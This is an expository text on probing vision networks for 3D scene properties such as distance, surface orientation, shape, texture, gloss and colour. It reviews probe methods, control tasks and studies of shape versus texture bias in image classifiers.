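One unit in InceptionV1 seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which is puzzling. Cammarata and colleagues looked at photographs that activated it and found the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They decided that the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They use it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since what it detects falls between an abstract shape and a real object.

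The two descriptions lead to different predictions, however. The rim of a cup seen from 30 degrees above its plane appears half as high as it is wide, and from 60 degrees about 0.87 times as high. A unit for round rims should respond to both views, while a unit for one shape of ellipse should respond to only one of them, and also to that ellipse drawn on a flat card facing the camera. People can't tell which description is right from photographs of cups, because they see the tilt whether or not the unit represents it.

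## Can the scene be read out of the network's activations?

A depth camera measures the distance to every visible surface. From how that distance changes from point to point, researchers can calculate the true tilt of a surface, such as a cup's rim. They can then train a *probe*, a small model that predicts such measurements from a network's activations. Probes are the usual test of explicitness, and they cover the distances and tilts that Network Dissection's labels left out.

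### How a probe works

To build a probe for distance, a researcher runs photographs through a trained network and records the activations of one layer. In a vision transformer, each patch gives a vector **h**, and the depth camera gives the true distance *d* of the surface in that patch. A linear probe predicts the distance as a weighted sum:

*d̂* = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **w** holds one weight per unit and *b* is a constant. Training chooses the values that make the mean squared error over all *N* patches as small as possible:

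loss = (1/*N*) Σ (*d̂*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)²

A probe that reads only two units, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 1, converts activations of 4 and 5 into an estimated distance of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 + 1 = 2 metres. If the surface is 2.3 metres away, this patch adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. The network's own weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. The researcher then measures the probe's error on photographs not used in training, preferably of other rooms, because a probe with hundreds of weights can partly memorise the rooms in its training set.

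To predict a category, such as the name of an object, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained one such probe after each main block of a ResNet that names objects. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the names wrong. The error fell at almost every block and reached 31% after the last one.

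The later blocks can't contain more information about the object than the pixels do, but they can make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the numbers in an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to escape. DiCarlo and Cox had made a similar argument about the brain in *Untangling Invariant Object Recognition* (2007). As a face turns or the light changes, the signals from the eye vary so much that no flat boundary separates one person's face from another's. In their view, later stages of the visual system rearrange the signals until such a boundary exists. A linear probe tests for this kind of boundary in a network's activations.

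Training a classifier directly pushes its last layer to make object names readable by a weighted sum, but does not do the same for distance. If a simple probe can read distance from a classifier, the network has made distance explicit as a by-product of learning to name objects.

### Distance and surface orientation

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) compared networks that learned from very different tasks. Their probe is a small convolutional network that reads three layers at once. They chose a nonlinear probe because they saw no reason why a network should encode 3D properties linearly. For each pixel in a photograph of a room, the probe assigns probabilities to 256 distances between 0 and 10 metres, about 4 centimetres apart, and predicts the average distance weighted by those probabilities. If it gives half the probability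 to 2 metres and half to 3, it predicts 2.5 metres.

A predicted distance counts as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, so for a surface 2 metres away, anything from 1.6 to 2.5 metres is correct. For photographs of single objects, the probe predicts relative distance, from 0 for the nearest visible point to 1 for the farthest. For orientation, the table gives the share of pixels where the prediction is within 11.25 degrees of the truth.

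| Network | What it learned to do | Distance, rooms | Distance, objects | Orientation, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different crops of a photograph | 93% | 69% | 62% |
| DeiT III | Name objects | 87% | 60% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generate images from text | 83% | 52% | 58% |
| MiDaS | Estimate distance | 79% | 59% | 50% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 68% | 36% | 45% |
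| CLIP | Match photographs with captions | 52% | 25% | 29% |

DINOv2 did best, although it wasn't trained on distances. It even beat MiDaS, a larger network trained to estimate distance. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the networks differ in many ways. For example, DINOv2's makers chose its training photographs partly by using the collection of room photographs that El Banani and colleagues used for the test. CLIP's low score can't be due to its captions alone, because when El Banani and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP trained on the same captioned images, the vision transformer scored 52% and a convolutional network scored 78%.

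The probe's distance maps for CLIP and MAE were blurry and seemed to reflect rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". CLIP's orientation maps looked plausible for rooms but were clearly wrong for objects photographed from many angles, where such rules help less.

Even DINOv2 may not contain a single model of the surface. Across pixels, the correlation between the errors of the distance and orientation probes was only 0.13. With a single model, the two probes might be expected to fail in the same places, since orientation follows from distance. This evidence is only suggestive, because a wall that the distance probe places half a metre too far away can still have the right orientation.

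DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, seems to follow the same pattern. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) examined all 24 layers of a version of DINOv3 on 100 photographs of rooms. Distance became more predictable with each layer. The paper also averaged the patch vectors of each photograph and tested whether pairs of photographs whose averages differed more also had distance maps that differed more. This agreement also rose towards the last layers. But bathrooms and lecture halls differ in much besides distance, so this test can't separate distance from the type of room.

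VGGT (2025) is a network that estimates distances, the 3D positions of points and the position of the camera from one or more photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that VGGT improved on all three tasks tested when DINOv3 replaced DINOv2 inside it. This is good evidence that DINOv3 is useful for 3D tasks, but weak evidence about what it made explicit before VGGT's training, because that training also adjusted DINOv3's weights.

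### Shadows, support and materials

A scene description should also include relations, such as which object casts a shadow. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, turned seven properties into yes-or-no questions about two regions of a photograph. They averaged the activations over each region and trained a linear classifier on the difference between the two averages. They kept the signs of the difference when the order of the regions matters, as in "Does B support A?", and took absolute values when it doesn't.

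The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair with the answer "yes" above a random pair with the answer "no", so guessing gives 50%.

| Question about two regions | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one farther away than the other? | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 94.9% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Are they on the same plane? | 92.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
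| Does one support the other? | 90.6% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Are they parts of one object that something partly hides? | 81.2% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Are they made of the same material? | 78.7% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 71.8% | 82.1% | 86.0% |

OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP. Its 99.2% for distance seems to contradict CLIP's poor result in El Banani and colleagues' study, but Zhan and colleagues tested a much larger network on a far easier question. Their classifier only had to pick which of two regions was farther away, and they left out pairs whose average distances differed by less than a factor of 1.2. Whether CLIP encodes distance therefore depends on how much detail the probe has to recover.

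A classifier may also be able to answer some of these questions using shortcuts. A shadow usually touches the object that casts it, and a thing on a table usually appears higher in the picture than the table's front edge. If the region vectors contain information about position, a classifier could score well above 50% without any representation of light or weight. Material is probably harder to guess this way, since two paintings behind glass may look nothing alike. Zhan and colleagues say the lower scores on material and partly hidden objects may mean that the networks don't represent these properties well, or that a linear probe is too simple to recover them.

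### Generators that return maps of the scene

An image generator can give its answer as a picture, so a researcher can try to make it produce a distance map in place of a photograph. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, did this with StyleGAN, an older generator that turns a list of numbers *w* into a picture *G*(*w*). They found a fixed list of numbers *d*_c such that

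*G*(*w* + *d*_c) = the distance map of the picture *G*(*w*)

The same *d*_c works for every *w*, at least approximately. Other lists produce maps of surface orientation, reflectance, shading or object regions. Most of these are the intrinsic images that Barrow and Tenenbaum wanted, and StyleGAN's training set contained none of them. Adding the same numbers every time leaves little room for new computation, so this is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe gives. According to Bhattad and colleagues, the maps also remain stable when the lighting changes, unlike those from the best dedicated programs of the time.

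Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the idea to other generators with small adapters. An adapter leaves a grid of weights *W* as it is but adds the product of two narrow grids:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, while an adapter with *B* at 1,000 by 8 and *A* at 8 by 1,000 has 16,000, or 1.6% as many. Adapters of width 8 recovered orientation, distance, reflectance and shading from almost all the generators tested, and 250 example images were enough for orientation. Better generators tended to give better maps of these properties.

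The small number of examples suggests that the adapter mostly redirects information already present in the generator. However, an adapter changes the generator's computation, so it isn't a readout of frozen activations. The reference answers also came from other networks that estimate distance or orientation, so a good score means agreement with those networks, including their mistakes.

More extensive tuning makes it harder still to draw conclusions about the original generator. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) probed the video generator CogVideoX and Aether, a version of it that another team had tuned on 3D tasks. The error in the 3D positions of points was about 10% lower for Aether on videos of large scenes, but about 3% higher on videos of single objects. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because Aether's extra training consisted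 mostly of large synthetic scenes. If so, a map from a tuned generator partly reflects the tuning.

If a generator accepts instructions in words, one can ask it for a distance map without training anything. But large generators learn from pictures collected from the web, which include distance maps, so they may have learned to imitate them. A convincing map could then follow the same rough rules as CLIP's. StyleGAN's training rules out this explanation.

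### Controls

A probe's score means little unless we know how well the same probe does without anything the network learned. The simplest control is to train the probe on raw pixels, and another is to train it on the activations of an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Alain and Bengio ran both controls on images of handwritten digits. The error was 8% with raw pixels and 2% with the layers of an untrained network. Random layers can thus make a property easier for a probe to read out, so a probe that gets 98% of digits right doesn't show that the network learned anything. For the thousand object names mentioned above, raw pixels gave an error of 99%, so researchers have to run these controls separately for every property.

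Tests for distance also need a control for position in the picture. Suppose a camera looks horizontally across a level floor from a height of 1.5 metres. A floor patch that appears 45 degrees below the horizon is 1.5 metres away along the floor, one at about 27 degrees is 3 metres away, and one at 14 degrees is about 6 metres away. Someone could work out all three distances from the patches' heights in the picture alone. Vision transformers add position to every patch vector, so a probe can use it to estimate distance. The control is a probe that receives only each patch's row and column. El Banani and colleagues compared trained networks with one another but not with such a probe, so it is hard to say how much of CLIP's 52% came from the network's analysis of the photograph.

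Research on language models offers a stricter version of this control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning steps leads to success. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on shuffled ones, so they had detected something besides position. The equivalent for photographs would be to take the patches from one row and column across thousands of photographs and test whether the probe can still separate near surfaces from far ones.

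The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. No rule of grammar helps with this control task, so the probe can only memorise each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

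The same method can work for photographs. Suppose a probe labels patches "near" or "far" with 92% accuracy. The researcher sorts the patches into a few thousand groups that look alike, such as plain white wall or dark wood grain, and tosses a coin to label each group "near" or "far". If the probe gets 70% on these labels, its selectivity is 92 − 70 = 22 points. Guessing would get 50%, so the 70% shows that the probe can memorise many of the arbitrary labels. A more powerful probe that got 94% on the real task and 90% on the control would be more accurate, but its selectivity would be only 4 points, so it would be weaker evidence about the network.

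Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in practice. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference gives a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

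Low selectivity means only that we can't tell what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so it doesn't show that a property is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word make random labels for words easier to learn. In the same way, a layer that preserved fine detail about wood grain would make the coin-toss labels easy to learn, and this would lower the selectivity of a probe for distance even if the layer also made distance explicit.

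High selectivity can also mislead, and this matters more for scene descriptions. A probe that relied mainly on position would look highly selective, because position helps predict real distances but hardly helps predict labels based on appearance. Suppose a probe given only each patch's row and column gets 88%. The network's activations then add just 4 points, although the selectivity is still 22.

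When the probe predicts a distance in metres, there is no accuracy to subtract. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the share of the control's error that the probe removes:

1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

If a probe is off by 0.4 metres on average, and by 1.6 metres after the true distances are shuffled, the probe removes 1 − 0.4/1.6 = 75% of the error. By the same formula, if a position-only probe is off by 0.8 metres, the activations remove only half of the error it leaves.

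### Did the probe find the answer or compute it?

A probe can correctly identify a property of the scene that the network never computed, because the probe can compute it itself. In the example of the bump on the wall, no weighted sum of the shading and the direction of the light could tell bumps from dents, but a probe with one extra layer can learn to multiply the two and so distinguish the shapes. Hewitt and Liang point out that, more generally, if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from that layer.

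There is no agreed limit on how powerful a probe may be. *Splat and Distill* (2026) uses linear probes for distance and orientation, while El Banani and colleagues object to linear probes and use one that combines several layers. Their objection is reasonable, since a network could represent distance accurately in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. But the success of a more powerful probe is weaker evidence that the distance is explicit in Marr's sense.

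*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) describes a probe that combines several views of a scene, and argues that the probe "merely reads out the geometric structure already present" because the network stays frozen. But the probe can still learn to compute something new when the network is frozen.

Huang and colleagues' study of video models gives some idea of how much a probe can compute. Their probe, a small transformer with four layers, receives the activations for four frames of a video and predicts the 3D positions of visible points, their distances and how the camera moved. As a lower control, they used DINOv2, which processed each frame separately. Its activations for one frame can't depend on the others, so the probe itself had to compute how the frames fit together. As an upper control, they used Fast3R, a network trained to predict 3D points from several images.

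On videos of single objects, the probe's score for the camera's movement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for DINOv2, 0.74 for the video generator WAN2.1-14B and 0.77 for Fast3R. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe could do a good part of the task with activations that did not relate the frames to each other. The generator's lead over DINOv2 is therefore better evidence about the generator than its score alone. On larger scenes, which Fast3R's training had not included, the generator scored higher than Fast3R on every measure.

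Huang and colleagues also repeated the test on the larger scenes with a probe half as wide. The error in point positions rose by about 25% for the generator and 19% for DINOv2, but the order of the networks stayed the same. As with Network Dissection's counts, the ranking is more trustworthy than any single figure. The "true" positions in this study came from VGGT, which had all the frames of each video, so the errors measure disagreement with VGGT's estimates.

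The amount of training data needed is another clue, since a readout should need fewer examples than a computation learned from scratch. Huang and colleagues trained one version of VGGT on the video generator's frozen activations and another, as usual, with image features that training could adjust. The first version usually did better with less than 10% of the examples than the second did with all of them. The activations therefore seem to represent 3D structure in a form that is easy to use, even if the system trained on them still has a lot to compute.

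Even a linear probe with good controls doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed Stable Diffusion for distance, then changed the activations to test whether the network used that information.

### Do different views give the same scene?

A network could give accurate distances for each photograph of a chair without representing that the photographs show the same chair. El Banani and colleagues tested whether networks match views of the same object, without training a probe. They took a patch in one photograph of an object and found the patch with the most similar activations in another photograph of it. They counted the match as correct if both patches showed nearly the same point on the object.

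In DINOv2's last layer, 91% of the matches were correct when the camera had turned by less than 30 degrees, but only 32% at 90 to 120 degrees. In one of Stable Diffusion's middle layers, the share fell from 91% to 11%. With large changes of view, Stable Diffusion's activations matched one chair leg with another, apparently the one on the same side of the picture. On aeroplanes, they matched left stabilisers with right ones but still matched the vertical one correctly. El Banani and colleagues concluded that the activations combine the type of part with its position in the picture and are not consistent in 3D.

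However, representing distance explicitly can lower a network's score on the matching test. If a cup is 40 centimetres from one camera and 80 from another, a feature that accurately represents distance from the camera must have different values in the two photographs, which makes the patches less similar. Marr's 2.5-D sketch would have this problem too.

Huang and colleagues found evidence that one network can match points better than another but represent 3D structure less well. DINOv2 was especially good at matching points between video frames, even better than V-JEPA, a network trained on video. Yet the probe recovered the 3D positions of points much better from V-JEPA. Huang and colleagues suggest that some activations in video models follow motion, which can differ from frame to frame even for the same point.

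*Multi-View Foundation Models* tests consistency more directly by having a probe predict surface orientations in one set of coordinates for all views. Suppose one camera faces a wall and another sees it at an angle of 60 degrees. A probe for single photographs should give a different orientation for each photograph, because it uses each camera's own coordinates, whereas a probe that uses shared coordinates has to give the same orientation for both. This test comes closer to Marr's 3-D model, but the probe can exchange information between the views, so part of the consistency may again come from the probe itself.

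## Does a feature follow the scene or the look of the image?

In the dependence test, an experimenter varies the scene variable *s* while holding the nuisance variables *n* fixed, then varies *n* while holding *s* fixed. Comparing two views of the same chair is one example. The test works on a single unit and needs no probe, but it requires pictures that differ only in *s* or only in *n*, which ordinary collections rarely contain.

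### Dividing up a feature's variance

Suppose someone can draw an animal with any combination of shape and skin, and one feature responds to four such pictures as follows.

| | Cat texture | Elephant texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Elephant shape | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

To summarise the result, we can calculate the share of the feature's variance that is due to one factor:

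share due to *s* = Var(E[φ | *s*]) / Var(φ)

Here φ is the feature's value, E[φ | *s*] is its average over all pictures with the same *s*, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The four values lie 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45 from their mean of 0.55, so the variance is (0.2025 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.2025)/4 = 0.1325. The averages for the two shapes lie 0.1 from the mean, so their variance is 0.01, and shape explains 0.01/0.1325, or 7.5%, of the variance. The averages for the two textures lie 0.35 from the mean, so texture explains 0.1225/0.1325, or 92.5%.

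Ordinary photographs show cats only with cat fur and elephants only with elephant skin. On these, the feature gives 1.0 for every cat and 0.1 for every elephant, so it looks like an excellent cat detector. The formula wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because shape and texture always change together in these photographs, so each explains 100% of the variance. The calculation is useful only when the images also include cats with elephant skin and elephants with cat fur.

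A feature can depend on a factor even when that factor explains only a small share of its variance. For example, if the light comes from above half the time, the unit that responds to shading on a wall, *a* = *s* × *n*, averages 0 over bumps and 0 over dents, so shape explains none of its variance. Lighting explains none of it either, because the response depends entirely on the combination of the two. But turning a bump into a dent under the same light always flips the sign of the unit's output, so experimenters should also compare individual pairs of pictures.

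A scene property can explain a high share of a feature's variance because the test covered too narrow a range. For example, a feature might equal an object's height divided by its distance, which is roughly the size of its image. For a cup 8 centimetres tall and a jug 16 centimetres tall, seen at 40 and 80 centimetres, height and distance each explain 47% of the variance. If the experimenter uses only distances of 40 and 44 centimetres, height explains 98%, and the feature seems to represent real size.

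### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a study of convolutional networks (CNNs), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures from 16 categories, including cats, elephants, bottles and clocks. They combined photographs of objects with photographs of textures using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the fine patterns of another. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had already classified correctly, so a network's classification of a combined image would show which of two familiar cues it followed.

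Ten people and the four networks assigned each image to a category. The people saw it for a fraction of a second, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The usual score for this test is the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In one example, ResNet-50 assigned a 64% probability of "Indian elephant" to an image of a cat with elephant skin.

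The result concerns GoogLeNet's outputs, not its units, so it doesn't directly contradict *Zoom In*, in which Olah and his colleagues found circuits for dog heads and cars in that network. A unit in a middle layer could respond to an arrangement of parts even if the last layer gave more weight to fur. But the result does make it risky to infer from such units that the network recognises objects by their shape.

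Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so it can rise even when a network recognises no more shapes. Suppose a network's answers match the shape in 20 of 100 images and the texture in 70, which gives a shape bias of 22%. If damage to its texture features reduces the 70 to 5 while the 20 stays the same, the shape bias rises to 80%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated what the object was, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The network also learned to recognize objects without relying on their texture. On repainted photographs, its top five answers included the right name 79.0% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. So the network's design doesn't force it to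 rely on texture. In ordinary photographs, texture predicts an object's name so well that training does little to make the network learn anything else.

### Parts without their arrangement

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested how well a network can recognize objects without using their overall shape. The network, BagNet, computes how strongly each patch of 33 by 33 pixels, taken separately, supports each object name, then averages the results over the photograph. Because the average doesn't depend on where the patches are, a photograph of five loose wheels would support "bicycle" more strongly than a photograph of an actual bicycle.

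BagNet's top five guesses included the right name for 87.6% of the photographs. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels, it did about as well as AlexNet. Some of its evidence came from outside the object. For example, it often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera.

A good score on ImageNet therefore doesn't show that a network represents the overall shape of anything. Other networks don't necessarily work as BagNet does, but Brendel and Bethge found similarities. When they scrambled photographs, keeping local patterns but destroying their arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered parts of a photograph separately and then together. For VGG-16, when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect of covering them together was close to the sum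 of their separate effects, as it would be if the network simply added up local evidence. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this pattern.

Baker, Lu and colleagues, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, removed texture by showing VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, 40 black silhouettes. The right name was among the network's top five answers for 20 of them, so it evidently made some use of outlines. To find out how, the researchers made two altered versions of six silhouettes that the network had recognised. One version rearranged the parts but kept most of the local curves, and the other kept the overall shape but gave it a jagged, sawtooth edge.

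| | Parts rearranged | Jagged edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, right name in its top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, correct after one second | about a quarter | 92% |

Baker and colleagues concluded that the network uses short pieces of outline, such as the claw of a hammer, but not how the pieces fit together. Six shapes are very few, though, and the jagged edges may have added a misleading cue as well as removing smooth curves, because the network's answers for those silhouettes included poodles and other curly-haired dogs. The rearranged shapes are better evidence, because the network kept giving the right name when the pieces were out of place.

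In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, texture had no clear advantage over shape. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, and VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for five and the texture for four. The network gave the shape's name a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that this difference could come from the training photographs, since sofas can have any upholstery while leopards all have similar fur. If so, whether a network goes by shape or by texture may depend on the kind of object.

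Fluidity lists all three studies among the sources for Chapman's chapter. They support his claim about shallow patterns quite well for classifiers of that period, but they don't establish whether it applies to later networks.

### Has the texture bias gone away?

Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their network matched people's balance of shape and texture better than earlier networks had. It had 22 billion weights, compared with 4 billion for the largest previous vision transformer of the same general kind. A strong preference for texture is therefore not a fixed property of trained networks. Attributing the change to size is harder, because this network also differs from ResNet-50 in design. Shape bias measures a preference, so a higher score may partly reflect weaker use of texture.

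Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that even the older networks never preferred texture. They object that style transfer carries over colours and bits of outline along with the texture, so an answer that matches the texture image may be a response to the colours or outlines instead. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so texture fills much more of the picture than shape does. The human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

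Their alternative to conflicting cues is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut a photograph into a grid and shuffle the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture, they apply a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

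| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture of the images, but nearly three quarters when they shuffled small pieces. They conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy after the small pieces were shuffled. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

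The comparison between shape and texture is less secure than the one between networks, because Burgert and colleagues didn't weaken the two cues equally. By their own measures, on 800 photographs, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The two measures aren't on a common scale, so we can't correct for the difference exactly, but a network might well have lost more accuracy under a stronger filter. Shuffling also creates straight edges that weren't in the scene. They acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without removing it and may add artefacts.

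Their result also supports Chapman's argument more than the paper's title suggests. Baker and colleagues thought VGG-19 was using local shape, and a patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain a good deal of it. A classifier that recognises a hammer by its claw does not have a texture bias, but it may still be checking for simple patterns.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether networks use the arrangement of parts. An image generator made 72 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square pieces. For instance, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it correctly names both animals in a pair from nine options, so guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. A network can't raise this score merely by ignoring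 texture.

The results for 86 networks varied widely, and the best networks approached human performance. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, got 77.8% of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained to name objects got only 23.6%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2 scored 61.1% and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The three BagNets scored between 1% and 6%. They are a useful control because patterns at the joins between pieces might reveal the animal, and a network that sees only small patches would be well suited to detecting them.

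Training on repainted photographs raised the shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. So the rise from 22% to 81% in the original study probably doesn't mean the network had learned how parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues also support one of Burgert and colleagues' objections. When they removed the background texture from images of the cat-and-elephant kind, without changing the networks or the shapes, the shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as it did from training on repainted photographs.

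The researchers also compared the networks' internal activations for a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces, two wolves made of different pieces, and a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces. The first two comparisons cover both halves of the dependence test, because one changes only the animal and the other changes only the pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, pictures that shared pieces had the most similar activations. By the last layers, the activations for two wolves were more alike than those for a wolf and an elephant with the same pieces, and sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the most influence on similarity through the last layer.

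DINOv2 seems to depend on information from distant parts of the picture. The anagram score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in a middle layer use information only from patches within two steps of it, but hardly changed when they let it use only patches farther away. A list of local patterns, however long, therefore describes a network like this poorly. Chapman could still say that the network has learned larger patterns, but he would have to explain in what sense they are shallow.

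### Fur is part of the scene

Even a perfect score on the anagrams would not show whether a network's features follow the scene or the look of the image. A wolf's parts are arranged both in the animal and in the picture, and a network could learn their arrangement in the picture without learning their arrangement in the animal. Similarly, texture can mean a pattern in the image or a property of the animal's surface.

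| | In the scene | In the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | The solid form of a cat | The cat's outline from one side |
| Texture | Hairs of a certain length and spacing | A pattern that repeats every few pixels |

An experiment that sets shape against texture compares the rows of this table, but the columns distinguish describing a scene from describing an image. Fur is a property of an animal's surface, so a network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may have identified the depicted surface correctly and given it more weight than a person would. A network that classifies the same image as a cat may only have matched an outline, which is very different when a cat is seen from the front rather than the side.

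Texture is the right cue for some scenes. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did. Fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns, so this reliance is not evidence of a shortcut.

Changes of viewpoint and light better distinguish features that follow the scene from those that follow the look of the image. If the camera moves from one metre away to two, hairs that were six pixels apart are now about three pixels apart. A feature that represents fur should respond as before, provided the hairs are still visible, while a feature that responds to a six-pixel pattern should not. If the cat turns around, its outline changes, but a feature that represents its solid form should respond as before. Moving a lamp changes the brightness of nearly every pixel but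 not the cat's form or fur.

### Gloss and colour in rendered scenes

Photographing the same cat from a hundred positions under a hundred lamps is hard. A rendering program calculates a picture from a three-dimensional model, so it is a simplified version of *g* and makes this much easier. Ten objects under ten lights from ten camera positions give 1,000 images, and an experimenter can then calculate the share of a unit's variance due to each factor and to their combinations.

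Gloss is a good test case because the image of a glossy surface depends on more than its gloss. The size and sharpness of the highlights on a polished vase also depend on how the surface curves and where the light comes from. A matte vase with white streaks painted on it could have similar bright spots. A feature that responds to bright spots would therefore often agree with gloss without representing it.

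Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, trained networks only to model images of rendered surfaces, without telling them anything about gloss, shape or light. The networks' internal activations still came to group the images by properties of the scene, including surface reflectance and lighting. This is evidence that a network can begin to separate the causes of an image without labels for them.

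The separation was imperfect. People judge the same material as more or less glossy depending on its shape and the light, and a linear readout of gloss from the networks made many of the same errors. The readout predicted people's judgements better than the true gloss did. A strict constancy test would count these errors against people as well as the network. Since it seems unreasonable to conclude that people don't perceive surfaces, a fairer standard is whether a feature follows gloss better than a simple measure such as the number of bright spots.

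Colour allows a sharper comparison because two different scenes can produce the same pixel. Suppose a lamp gives off red, green and blue light at strengths of 100, 80 and 40. White paper that reflects 80% of each sends 80, 64 and 32 to the camera. A yellowish card that reflects 80% of the red, 64% of the green and 32% of the blue sends the same amounts under a white light with a strength of 100 in each colour. People can usually tell the paper from the card by looking at the surroundings. This ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lights is called *colour constancy*.

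A feature that represents the colour of the surface must give the same value for the white paper under both lights, although the pixels differ. It must also give different values for the white paper under the yellowish lamp and the yellowish card under the white light, although their pixels are identical. A feature that responds to the colour of the pixels would fail both tests. The cat-and-elephant images are a less decisive test, because no two of them show the same local pattern on different surfaces.

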